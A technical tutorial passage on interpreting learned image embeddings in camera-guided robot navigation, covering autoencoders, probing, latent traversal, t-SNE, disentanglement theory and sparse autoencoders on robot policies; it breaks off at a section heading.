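# Interpreting Learned Image Embeddings in Robot Navigation After Training

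## What passes from the camera to the controller

A mobile robot that steers by camera has to turn a stream of images into motion commands. In many learned navigation systems, a neural network called the vision network compresses each colour or depth image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A controller then combines the embedding with the position of the goal and outputs a motion command, usually a speed and a turning rate. The controller may be a second neural network (a learned policy) or a planner that searches over possible paths. A controller can learn much more easily from a few dozen or a few hundred numbers than from thousands of pixels, but often nobody decides what each number means. Interpreting the embedding after training means finding out whether it carries quantities a person can name, such as the distance to the left wall or whether the way ahead is free, and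 whether the controller uses them.

In *DeRep* (Jin and Shimada, 2026), a drone's vision network turns a depth image of 60 by 80 pixels, or 4,800 distance readings, into 256 numbers. The controller receives those numbers together with the goal's relative position and the drone's own state, and outputs a velocity command of three numbers 20 times a second. *Using RGB Image as Visual Input for Mapless Robot Navigation* (Ma, Liu and Chen, 2019), which used a wheeled robot, compressed its input much more. It reduced a colour image of 9,216 values to 32 numbers, then added the distance and angle to the target and the robot's last motion.

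Each number in an embedding is a coordinate. In both robots, the embedding is also a bottleneck because everything the controller receives from the image passes through it. This makes the embedding a good place to look for what the controller can use from the image. If none of the 256 numbers depends on the wall to the left, the drone cannot react to that wall based on that image.

An embedding describes one image, but many robots also need to remember earlier ones. Hoeller, Wellhausen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a State Representation and Navigation in Cluttered and Dynamic Environments*, built a four-legged robot whose vision network produces a 32-number embedding of each depth image. A recurrent network then merges each new embedding and the camera's movement into a memory state of 128 numbers, which it carries from one time step to the next. In cluttered simulated rooms, a controller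 that received only the current embedding collided in 13% of runs, compared with 3% for one that received the memory state. With moving obstacles, the rates were 25% and 13%. The controller without memory typically collided by steering around an obstacle and then hitting it once it had left the camera's view.

Papers use the word "representation" for both the embedding of the current image and the controller's memory state, which can mislead. An obstacle behind the robot may well show up in the memory state, while the current embedding contains at most indirect hints of it. Decoding a wall's distance from the memory state therefore reveals something about a whole sequence of images and movements, but rather little about what the vision network extracts from a single image. The same robot often has both. For example, the drone in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement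 Learning* (2026) encodes each depth image as 128 numbers, which then go to a recurrent controller.

### How embeddings come to lack assigned meanings

An embedding is unconstrained when no part of training ties its coordinates to named quantities. Engineers produce such embeddings in several ways, and the method determines which information training favours.

The oldest of these methods, reconstruction, trains a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the image into the embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the embedding alone. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and original pixels. Engineers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder as the vision network.

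In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the embedding, and the decoder works from a random draw from these distributions. A second term in the training loss penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve, so that neighbouring embeddings tend to decode into similar images. Ma and colleagues chose a VAE because their plain autoencoder rebuilt its training images very well but unfamiliar ones poorly. With the VAE, the controller reached 80% success in one maze with a quarter of the experience needed by a network trained end to end. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) uses the same method to steer a low-cost robot through corridors, with two VAEs sharing one decoder so that simulated and real images end up in a common set of embeddings.

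Training an embedding to reconstruct images favours whatever covers many pixels. A wall might fill a third of the image and a chair leg only a few columns, so getting the wall wrong adds far more to the reconstruction error. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that its VAE preserves corridor layouts and obstacle boundaries but drops sharp detail, and it counts this as a benefit because losing detail discourages overfitting. That is reasonable for corridors, but less reassuring for a robot that has to avoid chair legs.

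Designers who want the embedding to hold particular content change what the decoder has to produce. Hoeller and colleagues trained it to produce a filtered depth image with holes filled and objects inflated, and collisions in rooms with unfamiliar objects fell from 30% to 8%. In *CMRL* (2026), the encoder takes in a raw depth image and the decoder must produce a collision-aware version of it. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) adds outputs that label ground, obstacles, stairs and ramps. Training with such labels already leans towards enforced semantics, the practice of deliberately tying the embedding to named quantities.

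Engineers can also skip reconstruction and train the vision network together with the controller. They either reward the robot for reaching goals without collisions (reinforcement learning) or have it copy an expert's recorded actions (imitation). In both cases, the training signal concerns the motion command, and adjustments pass back through the controller into the vision network. This favours information that helps to choose commands, in whatever form is convenient. Suppose a corridor robot does well by turning away from the nearer wall. The embedding then needs to preserve the difference between the left and right clearances, but not each clearance separately. As Jin and Shimada point out, such training suits the task but does not specify which information the embedding should preserve.

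Joint training can also work less well. In one comparison using reinforcement learning, a jointly trained drone succeeded in 33.5% of episodes in familiar kinds of obstacle fields, compared with 67.3% for a drone with a frozen autoencoder, meaning one whose weights stay fixed during later training. Hoeller and colleagues found a smaller gap. A jointly trained controller with memory failed in 6% of static scenes, compared with 3% for their own system.

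Imitation learning can train a controller without training the image encoder. The drone in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025) learns to copy an expert, but its 256-number embedding comes from a frozen VAE, so learning to fly did not affect what the embedding contains.

The training objective affects how much of each kind of information an embedding keeps, but an embedding can hold a good deal about reachability without being trained for it. Jin and Shimada froze several vision networks and trained new decoders on each. Using the autoencoder's embedding, a decoder correctly classified 87% of nearby map cells as reachable or unreachable by the drone, compared with 90% using an embedding trained specifically on reachability. With the reachability embedding, the error in path length fell more clearly, from 0.29 to 0.20 on a normalised scale, while the error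 in rebuilding the depth image more than tripled.

### LCLA: copying an expert's internal numbers

In the remaining method, engineers first train an expert in simulation on the true geometry of the scene, which a real robot would not have. They then train a vision network to reproduce the expert's internal numbers from images. *LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled indoor robot that receives an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair" and has to reach an object already in view.

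The expert, a network trained by reinforcement learning, takes in 159 numbers. Nine describe the goal's position and bearing and the robot's own motion. The other 150 describe obstacles. Software groups the blocked cells of an occupancy map (a grid seen from above that marks each cell as free or blocked) into 50 clusters, and gives each cluster's two position coordinates and its distance from the robot. The network passes these inputs through layers of 512, 256 and 128 numbers and outputs two wheel speeds.

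The expert takes 159 named inputs, 50 of which are obstacle distances. Each of the 512 numbers in its first layer mixes all 159 inputs, and each of the 256 numbers in the next layer mixes all 512. The reward depends only on how well the robot drives, so training doesn't assign any coordinate of these layers to an obstacle distance.

Subedi and colleagues then froze the expert and ran it for about 52,000 steps, recording the camera image, the instruction and the expert's internal numbers at each step. Adding four altered copies of every image produced about 260,000 training examples. A frozen vision-language model, already trained on images and text, extracts general features, and a smaller trainable network called an adapter turns them into a predicted embedding. On the robot, this prediction replaces the expert's own numbers, and the expert's remaining layers act as the controller.

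With $z$ for the expert's numbers, $\hat z$ for the prediction and $\pi$ for the remaining layers, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + 0.2\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(\hat z) - \pi(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The contrastive term pulls each prediction towards the expert's list for the same moment and away from its lists for other moments, comparing only their directions. The middle term penalises numerical error. The last term compares the resulting wheel commands, since a small error in $\hat z$ in a sensitive direction may change the steering a lot. Training with the numerical error term alone gave 49.0% success in the training room. Adding the command term gave 57.0%, adding the contrastive term instead gave 51.0%, and using all three gave 90.4%.

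The choice of layer mattered about as much. Subedi and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each candidate layer and tested them all in a room not used in training. Copying the 256-number layer gave 80.5% success, compared with 46.1% for the 512-number layer and 47.0% for the 128-number layer. They suggest that the middle layer discards irrelevant variation but keeps the information needed for control, though they proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

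| Success rate | Training room | Unfamiliar room | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with true geometry | 97.7% | – | – |
| LCLA | 90.4% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Same visual features, trained to copy actions directly | 60.1% | 49.3% | 40.2% |

The real-robot figures come from 82 trials per method, with no further training on real images. As engineering, the alignment clearly paid off.

To test what the adapter had copied, Subedi and colleagues trained linear probes, small models that predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the coordinates. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The probe for distance to the nearest obstacle scored 0.989 on the expert's own layer but near zero on the adapter's copy, which was made from camera images. The probes for the goal's position also scored near zero on the copy.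 Yet when the researchers fed both versions to the controller, the steering direction agreed in 84.3% of cases. The individual wheel commands agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60.

The copy therefore steers much like the original, although linear probes cannot read the geometry from it. The distance might still be encoded in a form that no weighted sum recovers, or the adapter might have learned something closer to "turn left here" and dropped the distance. Linear probes cannot distinguish these two possibilities. In either case, a clear probe result from the expert's layer would have been poor evidence about the copy, which is what drives the robot.

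### Four claims in "the embedding encodes walls"

People who work with these systems often say that an embedding "encodes" walls or free space. They could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example in a corridor | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Embeddings differ reliably between a wall at one metre and a wall at two | A probe that succeeds shows it; one that fails does not rule it out |
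| A probe can decode it | A small model predicts the wall's distance in corridors it was not trained on | Probe scores on new data, compared with suitable baselines |
| One coordinate stands for it | Coordinate 17 rises as the left wall gets closer and hardly reacts to anything else | Inspection of single coordinates |
| The controller uses it | Changing the wall's distance inside the embedding makes the robot steer differently | Ablation (removing a coordinate or direction) and direct edits to the embedding |

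If a probe can decode a quantity from the embedding, or the controller uses it, the embedding must contain it. But the embedding can also contain quantities that the probe cannot decode or the controller does not use. The training method suggests what to doubt most. A frozen VAE may preserve plenty that the controller never uses, because it was trained without the controller. When the encoder and controller are trained together, the first doubt is whether the embedding contains the quantity at all in the form a person would name.

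Later analysis cannot recover information that never entered the embedding. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) traces a robot arm's failures in cooking tasks to safety-relevant information that its learned state did not preserve.

Information that can be decoded from a policy's internal numbers does not necessarily guide its actions, as two studies of robot arms show. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Linear probes recovered the new target accurately from the policies' internal numbers, but in simulation the arms still went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, could read how far a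 task had advanced from a policy's internal numbers (R² of 0.95), but shifting those numbers along the probe's direction did not bring the arm's actions closer to those of a later stage.

In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) simulated two robots and a barrier with two corridors, one of them blocked. A scout that could see the blockage sent its embedding to a navigator that could not. Under continuous speed control, six different training set-ups all produced a navigator that took the same corridor every time, although linear probes could recover the blockage from the embedding. The navigator still took its usual corridor when the embedding was replaced with a single accurate bit identifying the blocked one. It had almost never tried the other corridor during training, so it had little chance to learn to use the message to choose between them. Flipping the bit changed how the robot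 drove within its usual corridor, but never which corridor it took. The claim that a controller uses a message is therefore incomplete without the decision that the message affects.

Confusing these claims can lead an engineer to repair the wrong part of the robot. An engineer who watched Wang and colleagues' navigator drive into the blocked corridor might well have retrained the vision network, which was working. The remedy was to have the controller choose a corridor once per run, after which it picked the clear one in 99.7% of episodes. Approving a robot is harder than debugging one, since there may be no failure yet to investigate. *InFeR* (2025) describes navigation policies trained by imitation as opaque and without any sign of impending failure, and *VISION-SLS* (2026) calls policies learned by reward or imitation difficult to certify. If a developer offers a good probe score for obstacle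 distance as reassurance, the assessor should ask whether the score comes from the embedding used on the robot, and whether the robot brakes differently when that distance changes.

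## Inspecting the embedding without labels, and why single coordinates mislead

Engineers usually start interpreting an embedding by inspecting it on a recorded drive. This takes perhaps an afternoon and requires no labels, such as measured wall distances. Inspection reveals faults such as a coordinate that never changes or a vision network that reacts strongly to lighting. But each of the usual methods can also lead an engineer to think a coordinate represents something it doesn't.

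### Plotting coordinates against time

The simplest method is to drive the robot around, save the embedding of every frame, and plot each coordinate over time next to the video. A flat curve suggests an unused coordinate. VAEs often produce unused coordinates because a coordinate that does little for the reconstruction settles at the standard normal distribution. A curve that jumps between nearly identical frames suggests noise, and one that shifts when someone switches on the lights depends at least partly on lighting.

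A curve that seems to follow one quantity may reflect another that changes at the same time. As a robot approaches the end of a corridor, the wall ahead gets closer, its texture looks coarser, the robot slows down and time passes. A smoothly falling curve matches all of these. With 256 curves, a few will also resemble almost any smooth signal by chance.

A made-up corridor with two clearances shows how badly this can go. Let $l$ be the clearance to the left wall and $r$ the clearance to the right wall, and suppose the vision network outputs

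$$z_1 = \frac{l + r}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{l - r}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

With the left wall at $l = 1$ m and the right wall at $r = 3$ m, the embedding is (2.83, −1.41). It preserves both distances, since $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals 1 and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals 3, and a probe could learn those weights from examples. But neither coordinate alone represents the distance to one wall. If the two distances vary independently with equal variance, $z_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, while $z_2$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $l$ and −0.71 with $r$.

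Suppose the engineer records a drive through a corridor that is 4 m wide throughout. The sum $l + r$ stays at 4, so $z_1$ stays at 2.83, while $z_2$ rises and falls with the left clearance. From a plot of this drive, the engineer could wrongly conclude that $z_1$ is unused and that $z_2$ measures the distance to the left wall. In fact, $z_2$ also depends on the corridor's width. When the robot is 1 m from the left wall, $z_2$ is −1.41 in this corridor but 0 in one that is 2 m wide. Recording drives in corridors of different widths would have exposed the mistake, but only if the engineer had thought to vary the width.

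Up to a constant factor, $z_1$ is the width of the corridor and $z_2$ is the robot's distance from the centre line, so both coordinates have everyday names even though neither corresponds to a single wall. A different mixture, such as $0.94\,l + 0.34\,r$, would have no everyday name. Whether a coordinate looks readable depends partly on which quantities the engineer has in mind.

### Changing one coordinate and decoding the image

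In latent traversal, the engineer encodes one camera image, changes one coordinate of the embedding in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes each altered embedding into an image. If the left wall slides away over the sequence of images and nothing else moves, the engineer labels that coordinate "left wall".

An autoencoder's own decoder can turn embeddings back into images, if the engineer kept it. For a vision network trained together with its controller, the engineer has to train a decoder afterwards.

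A traversal gives a good sense of what the decoder can draw from the embedding, but it is much weaker evidence of what a coordinate means, even when the decoder is perfect. Suppose a different network outputs $z_1 = l$ and $z_2 = l + r$, where $l$ and $r$ are the left and right clearances. With walls at 1 m and 3 m, the embedding is (1, 4). Raising $z_1$ to 2 while holding $z_2$ at 4 gives an image with both walls at 2 m, as if the robot had moved to the middle of the corridor. Raising $z_2$ to 5 while holding $z_1$ at 1 moves only the right wall. The engineer would wrongly label the first coordinate "position across the corridor" and the second "right wall", when the first is the left clearance and the second is the sum of the two clearances.

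The traversal misled the engineer because it shows how the scene changes when one coordinate moves and the others stay fixed, while the engineer wanted to know which changes in the scene move that coordinate. For a linear mixture, the two agree only if the mixing directions are at right angles to each other, as they are in the first corridor example but not in this one. In a simulator, the engineer can test this directly by moving one wall at a time and observing how the embedding changes. That requires control over the true clearances, which is nearly the same as having labels.

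Real decoders add further problems. A decoder trained on corridors tends to draw plausible corridors, even from an embedding that no real image would produce. Because decoders reconstruct thin objects poorly, varying a coordinate that responds to chair legs may produce a strip of images that look identical. A traversal also leaves out the controller, so it doesn't show how the coordinate affects steering.

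### t-SNE maps and clusters

Engineers also like to view all their frames at once, using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to draw each frame's list of numbers as a dot on a flat map. t-SNE turns the distances between frames into weights that are large for close neighbours and almost zero for all other frames. It then moves the dots until the weights on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. The engineer colours the dots by something known about each frame and looks for patches of one colour.

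A t-SNE map is useful for seeing which frames the network treats as similar. If simulated and real images of the same corridors form separate clusters, that is a useful warning before the robot leaves the simulator. But the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them mean little, because t-SNE mostly preserves close neighbours. The engineer also has to choose roughly how many neighbours count, and a low setting can make pure noise look clustered. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they form strings of dots whatever the network has learned.

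The colours can mislead even when the patches are real. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer magnetic microrobots through channels shaped like blood vessels. The policy outputs a heading from 77 numbers: the positions of the robot and the target, 36 points where simulated rays end at a vessel wall or at their maximum range, and the previous action. The researchers made a t-SNE map of the policy's last hidden layer and labelled each dot by the range its heading fell into. Dots with the same label grouped together clearly. Sun and colleagues called this consistent with a layer that captures action-relevant information, such as the direction of the goal and the local geometry.

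The patches on the map are consistent with a policy that takes account of the walls, but they would also be consistent with one that ignored them. The last hidden layer feeds straight into the heading, so states that call for different headings have to differ there. A policy that always drove directly at the target would probably produce the same kind of patches. The robot's movement clearly shows that it does react to its surroundings, since it steered through unfamiliar vessels and among 11 moving obstacles. To learn about walls from the map, one could colour the dots within a single heading group by distance to the nearest wall. A smooth change of colour would show something that the heading alone doesn't explain.

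Clustering algorithms such as k-means sort frames into a number of groups chosen in advance. They can help find all the doorways or all the overexposed images in a long recording. But k-means returns the requested number of groups even if the data has no natural groups. If $l$ and $r$ each vary evenly between 0.5 m and 3.5 m, the embeddings from the first corridor example fill a tilted square without gaps. K-means with four groups will cut that square into four pieces, but wall distance is continuous, so we have no reason to expect clusters.

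Both methods work from the distances between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance unchanged, so $(l, r)$ and $(z_1, z_2)$ give the same clusters and, apart from random variation, the same map. Therefore, neither method can show whether one coordinate stands for one wall.

### Why training for the task leaves coordinates mixed

One might hope that a controller works better with one wall per coordinate, so that training would move the vision network in that direction. Usually it has no reason to. Most learned controllers begin with a linear layer, which computes weighted sums $Wz + b$ of the embedding $z$. Suppose the vision network outputs $Az$ instead, where $A$ is any linear mixing that can be undone. A controller with first-layer weights $WA^{-1}$ then computes

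$$WA^{-1}(Az) + b = Wz + b ,$$

which is exactly what it computed before. Everything after the first layer is unaffected, and the robot drives identically.

In the corridor, a simple controller might set its turning rate to $0.5\,(l - r)$, where positive values mean left. With the left wall at 1 m and the right wall at 3 m, the rate is −1, a right turn away from the nearer wall. With the mixed embedding, the controller can compute the same rate as $0.71\,z_2$. Both versions produce the same driving, so a reward based on driving cannot distinguish them. Penalising large weights, which is common in training, does not favour one rotation over another either, because rotating a layer's weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged.

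Some designs do treat individual coordinates as special. For example, if the vision network sets all negative outputs to zero, it may be unable to produce a rotated version of its embedding, because some coordinates would have to be negative. The penalty in a VAE also acts on each coordinate separately. Such choices may favour some axes over others, but the favoured axes don't necessarily correspond to walls.

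*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that learn by predicting the embedding of the next observation from the current one, without reconstructing images. If the true quantities behind the observations are independent, follow standard normal distributions, and change smoothly over time, the best possible network of this kind recovers them up to an unknown rotation. The embedding then contains all the information about these quantities, but each coordinate may mix all of them. The paper gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife next to it. If one coordinate mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

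### The impossibility theorem

Researchers have long tried to train networks without labels so that each coordinate follows one underlying quantity, a goal they call disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data.

The theorem assumes at least two hidden quantities, $z_1$ to $z_d$, that vary independently, so their joint density is a product $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The images depend on these quantities, and the learning method receives only the images. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though each output of $f$ depends on every original quantity almost everywhere.

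A world built from $f(z)$ would therefore produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as the world built from $z$. We cannot tell from images alone which world is real, however many we collect, and a network that separates the quantities of one world mixes those of the other.

In the corridor example, if $l$ and $r$, measured from their averages, follow independent bell curves of equal spread, the same is true of the mixed coordinates. A collection of images generated by two independent walls is therefore indistinguishable from one generated by an independent width and offset. If the clearances were instead spread evenly over a range, a plain rotation would be detectable, because it turns the square of possible values into a diamond. But converting each clearance to a bell-curve scale, rotating there, and converting back gives coordinates that mix both walls and still fill the square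 evenly.

The proof covers only independent quantities, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real images have structure that a method might exploit, so the theorem leaves open whether some method works on images of corridors. It does rule out a method that works without assuming anything about either the model or the data.

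*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants designed for disentanglement and seven image collections, with 50 random starts per setting. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. A lucky run with poor settings could easily score higher than an unlucky run with the best settings. Settings that had worked on other data beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and the researchers could not distinguish good runs from bad ones using any of the scores available without labels.

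They also found that most of the variants made the random draws used in training uncorrelated across coordinates. However, the means of the VAE distributions generally became more correlated as the pressure towards disentanglement increased. People normally use these means as the embedding, so a low correlation between the draws during training is poor evidence that the coordinates a controller receives are separate.

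### Assumptions that can separate the quantities

Several responses to the theorem add an assumption about the images. Zheng and colleagues assume that different quantities tend to affect different pixels. In the corridor, the left clearance mostly changes the left side of the image and the right clearance mostly changes the right side, while each mixed coordinate changes both sides. Their method searches for the rotation in which the coordinates affect as few pixels as possible. They proved that this recovers each quantity, up to order and sign, if no two quantities affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects never cancel out exactly.

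The method works on an already trained network, which makes it attractive for a finished robot. But it assumes that the network represents each quantity linearly, and an engineer rarely knows in advance whether this is true. Overall brightness and camera tilt both change nearly every pixel, so the method could fail to separate them. Someone also still has to work out which recovered coordinate corresponds to the left wall.

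Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume instead that different quantities change the image in perpendicular directions. If an image is a list of pixel values, let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in that list when the left and right walls, respectively, move slightly. The assumption is that multiplying $a$ and $b$ pixel by pixel and adding the results gives zero, which holds in the corridor if the walls occupy separate pixels. For the mixed coordinates, the same sum is $(\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2)/2$, which is zero only if both walls change the image equally strongly. A wall at 1 m shifts in the image far more per centimetre than a wall at 3 m, so the condition favours separate coordinates for the walls over the mixed ones.

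Simon and colleagues proved that, under this condition and some technical ones, the quantities can be recovered without labels, even if they are statistically dependent. They argue that VAEs implicitly push towards such right angles, which would help explain why VAEs sometimes separate quantities despite the theorem. But for dependent quantities, the proof requires every combination of values to be possible. Many robots train in buildings where all corridors have the same width, say 4 m, so the left clearance determines the right one and the guarantee no longer applies.

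A little supervision can replace some of these assumptions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share the values of some quantities, without labels saying which ones. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out when such pairs, or other easily collected signals such as which of two images has the higher value of some quantity, are enough. A robot could collect pairs quite easily in a simulator, but it would have more trouble in a real corridor, where a step to the side changes both clearances.

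### More quantities than coordinates

The corridor example has as many coordinates as quantities, so the right rotation would give each quantity its own coordinate. A network may also represent more quantities than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. In that case, no choice of axes can give every quantity its own coordinate.

Suppose an embedding of two numbers has to signal a person, a door and a staircase. The network can assign them three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only a person is in view, the embedding is (1, 0). Measuring it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a controller that ignores negative values detects only the person. If a person and a door appear together, the embedding becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both are 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as these objects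 rarely appear together.

The first coordinate here responds positively to a person and negatively to the other two objects. Reading it alone would be misleading, and so would reading any rotated version of it alone. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) say that superposition is why no single coordinate of the wide layers in a robot policy has a meaning a person can name.

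### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large collection. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, the idea builds on decades of work on sparse coding. The researcher first runs the robot and records one layer's output, a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, at many moments. An encoder turns each list into $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ larger than $d$:

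$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a number in the new list can be switched off entirely. Each number belongs to a feature, which has a fixed direction $u_i$ of length one in the original space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength $\alpha_i$ of its feature, which is the encoder's number times a learned scale, and adds up the results:

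$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\,u_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Many recent versions drop the second term and instead keep only the $k$ strongest features, setting the rest to zero, where $k$ is often 64 or 100.

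None of this needs labels, but the resulting features have no names. A person usually looks at the moments when a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. To check the description, researchers fix the feature at a high value while the robot runs and see whether the robot's behaviour changes as expected.

### What sparse autoencoders found in robot policies

Most of the robot work so far concerns vision-language-action policies, large networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied two of these policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, using layers of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable.

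That result is weaker than it sounds, because a feature counted as interpretable if its activity lined up with any recognisable event or visual state, including a single scene from the training data. Swann and colleagues used a classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled features to sort all the features into general ones and memorised ones, which respond to a specific episode or scene. The classifier labelled 99.6% of OpenVLA's features as memorised. For π0.5, the share was 97.4% after training on 130 tasks and 89.2% after training on 1,545.

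Some of the general features were convincing, though. One was active whenever the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers forced it on, the arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Forcing on a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features is partly due to the method. These policies process an image as many patches, each with its own list of numbers. Swann and colleagues had averaged the lists for each frame into one, while Ahmed and colleagues kept them separate. They also used a fixed rule to name features from a list of concepts written in advance, and kept a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active on new episodes. In OpenVLA, many features passed this test, including on a task not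 used in the analysis, but no single raw coordinate did.

In π0.5 and a third policy, some raw coordinates in the part of the network that produces the motion command also passed. They mostly represented directions of motion, while the robot's state was spread over many coordinates. The microrobot map fits this pattern, since the action is the easiest thing to detect near the output.

Even a carefully named feature can have a surprising effect. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature on moved the arm as expected from its name for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, one feature was active during motion along the positive x axis, as its name indicated, but forcing it on cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

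Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features include what the controller needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's output with its reconstruction while the robot worked. In the middle of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation, yet task success fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build up. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

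Continuous output gives only partial protection, however. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five policies. One policy, π0.5, plans 50 movements at a time, with a list of numbers for each. Averaging those lists before reconstructing them cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction still had an R² above 0.95. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

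Sparse features do not necessarily predict more than the original numbers. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used both to predict whether OpenVLA would complete a task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.81 and the original numbers 0.80. But the features gave the researchers something to inspect. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and in those runs the arm tended to be stuck almost motionless near its target.

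### From wide layers to a short embedding

These sparse-autoencoder studies all examined models for robot arms, using layers with thousands of numbers. A navigation embedding of 8 to 256 numbers is much smaller, and some of the results apply to it better than others.

The argument about mixing applies in full to a short embedding. A controller can compensate for a rotation of 32 numbers as easily as one of 4,096, so a shorter list is no reason to expect readable coordinates. Superposition is less certain. It suits features that are usually absent, such as a flight of stairs or a person stepping out of a doorway, and a short embedding may well pack several of those together. But a corridor robot has a left and a right clearance in every frame. Those are more likely to be mixed as in the corridor example, and a sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to separating them.

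The sparsity penalty can even favour features for combinations of wall distances over features for individual walls. Ignoring the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, an autoencoder with one feature per wall would rebuild the earlier embedding (2.83, −1.41) using strengths of 1 and 3, so the penalty is proportional to 4. A single feature pointing straight at this embedding, meaning "1 m on the left and 3 m on the right", would need a strength of only 3.16, so its penalty is lower. With enough features available, training may well produce one for each common combination. A robot that has seen only a few corridors would then end up with features similar to the memorised features of the robot arms.

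In other respects, a short embedding is easier to work with. Ahmed and colleagues used an autoencoder with four times as many features as its input has numbers. At that ratio, an embedding of 32 numbers would have only 128 features, and one person could look through them all. The vision network has also already reduced each image to a single list, so there are no patches left to average, although detail may have been lost earlier.

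The reconstruction test of Jin and colleagues applies directly to navigation and is worth running before anyone names a feature. The engineer replaces the embedding with its reconstruction, drives the usual test routes in simulation, and counts collisions. Most navigation controllers output continuous speeds, so they may tolerate small errors as π0.5 did. But the average reconstruction score can stay high even when the reconstruction omits a thin obstacle, because such an obstacle barely changes the embedding.

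Wall distances can be tested more directly. A simulator provides both clearances in every frame, so an engineer can test whether any weighted sum of the 32 numbers gives the left clearance, even if no single axis or sparse feature represents it.

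## Collecting labels and training a probe

An engineer can test whether some weighted sum of the coordinates gives the left clearance by collecting many frames with known clearances and training a probe to predict the clearance from the embedding. Language researchers widely adopted this method between about 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues recount that these researchers asked whether properties such as sentence length could be extracted from a network's layers. Training a probe often takes only seconds. Most of the work is in choosing what to predict, collecting labels and splitting the data, and most of the mistakes occur in those steps too.

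### Turning "wall" into something measurable

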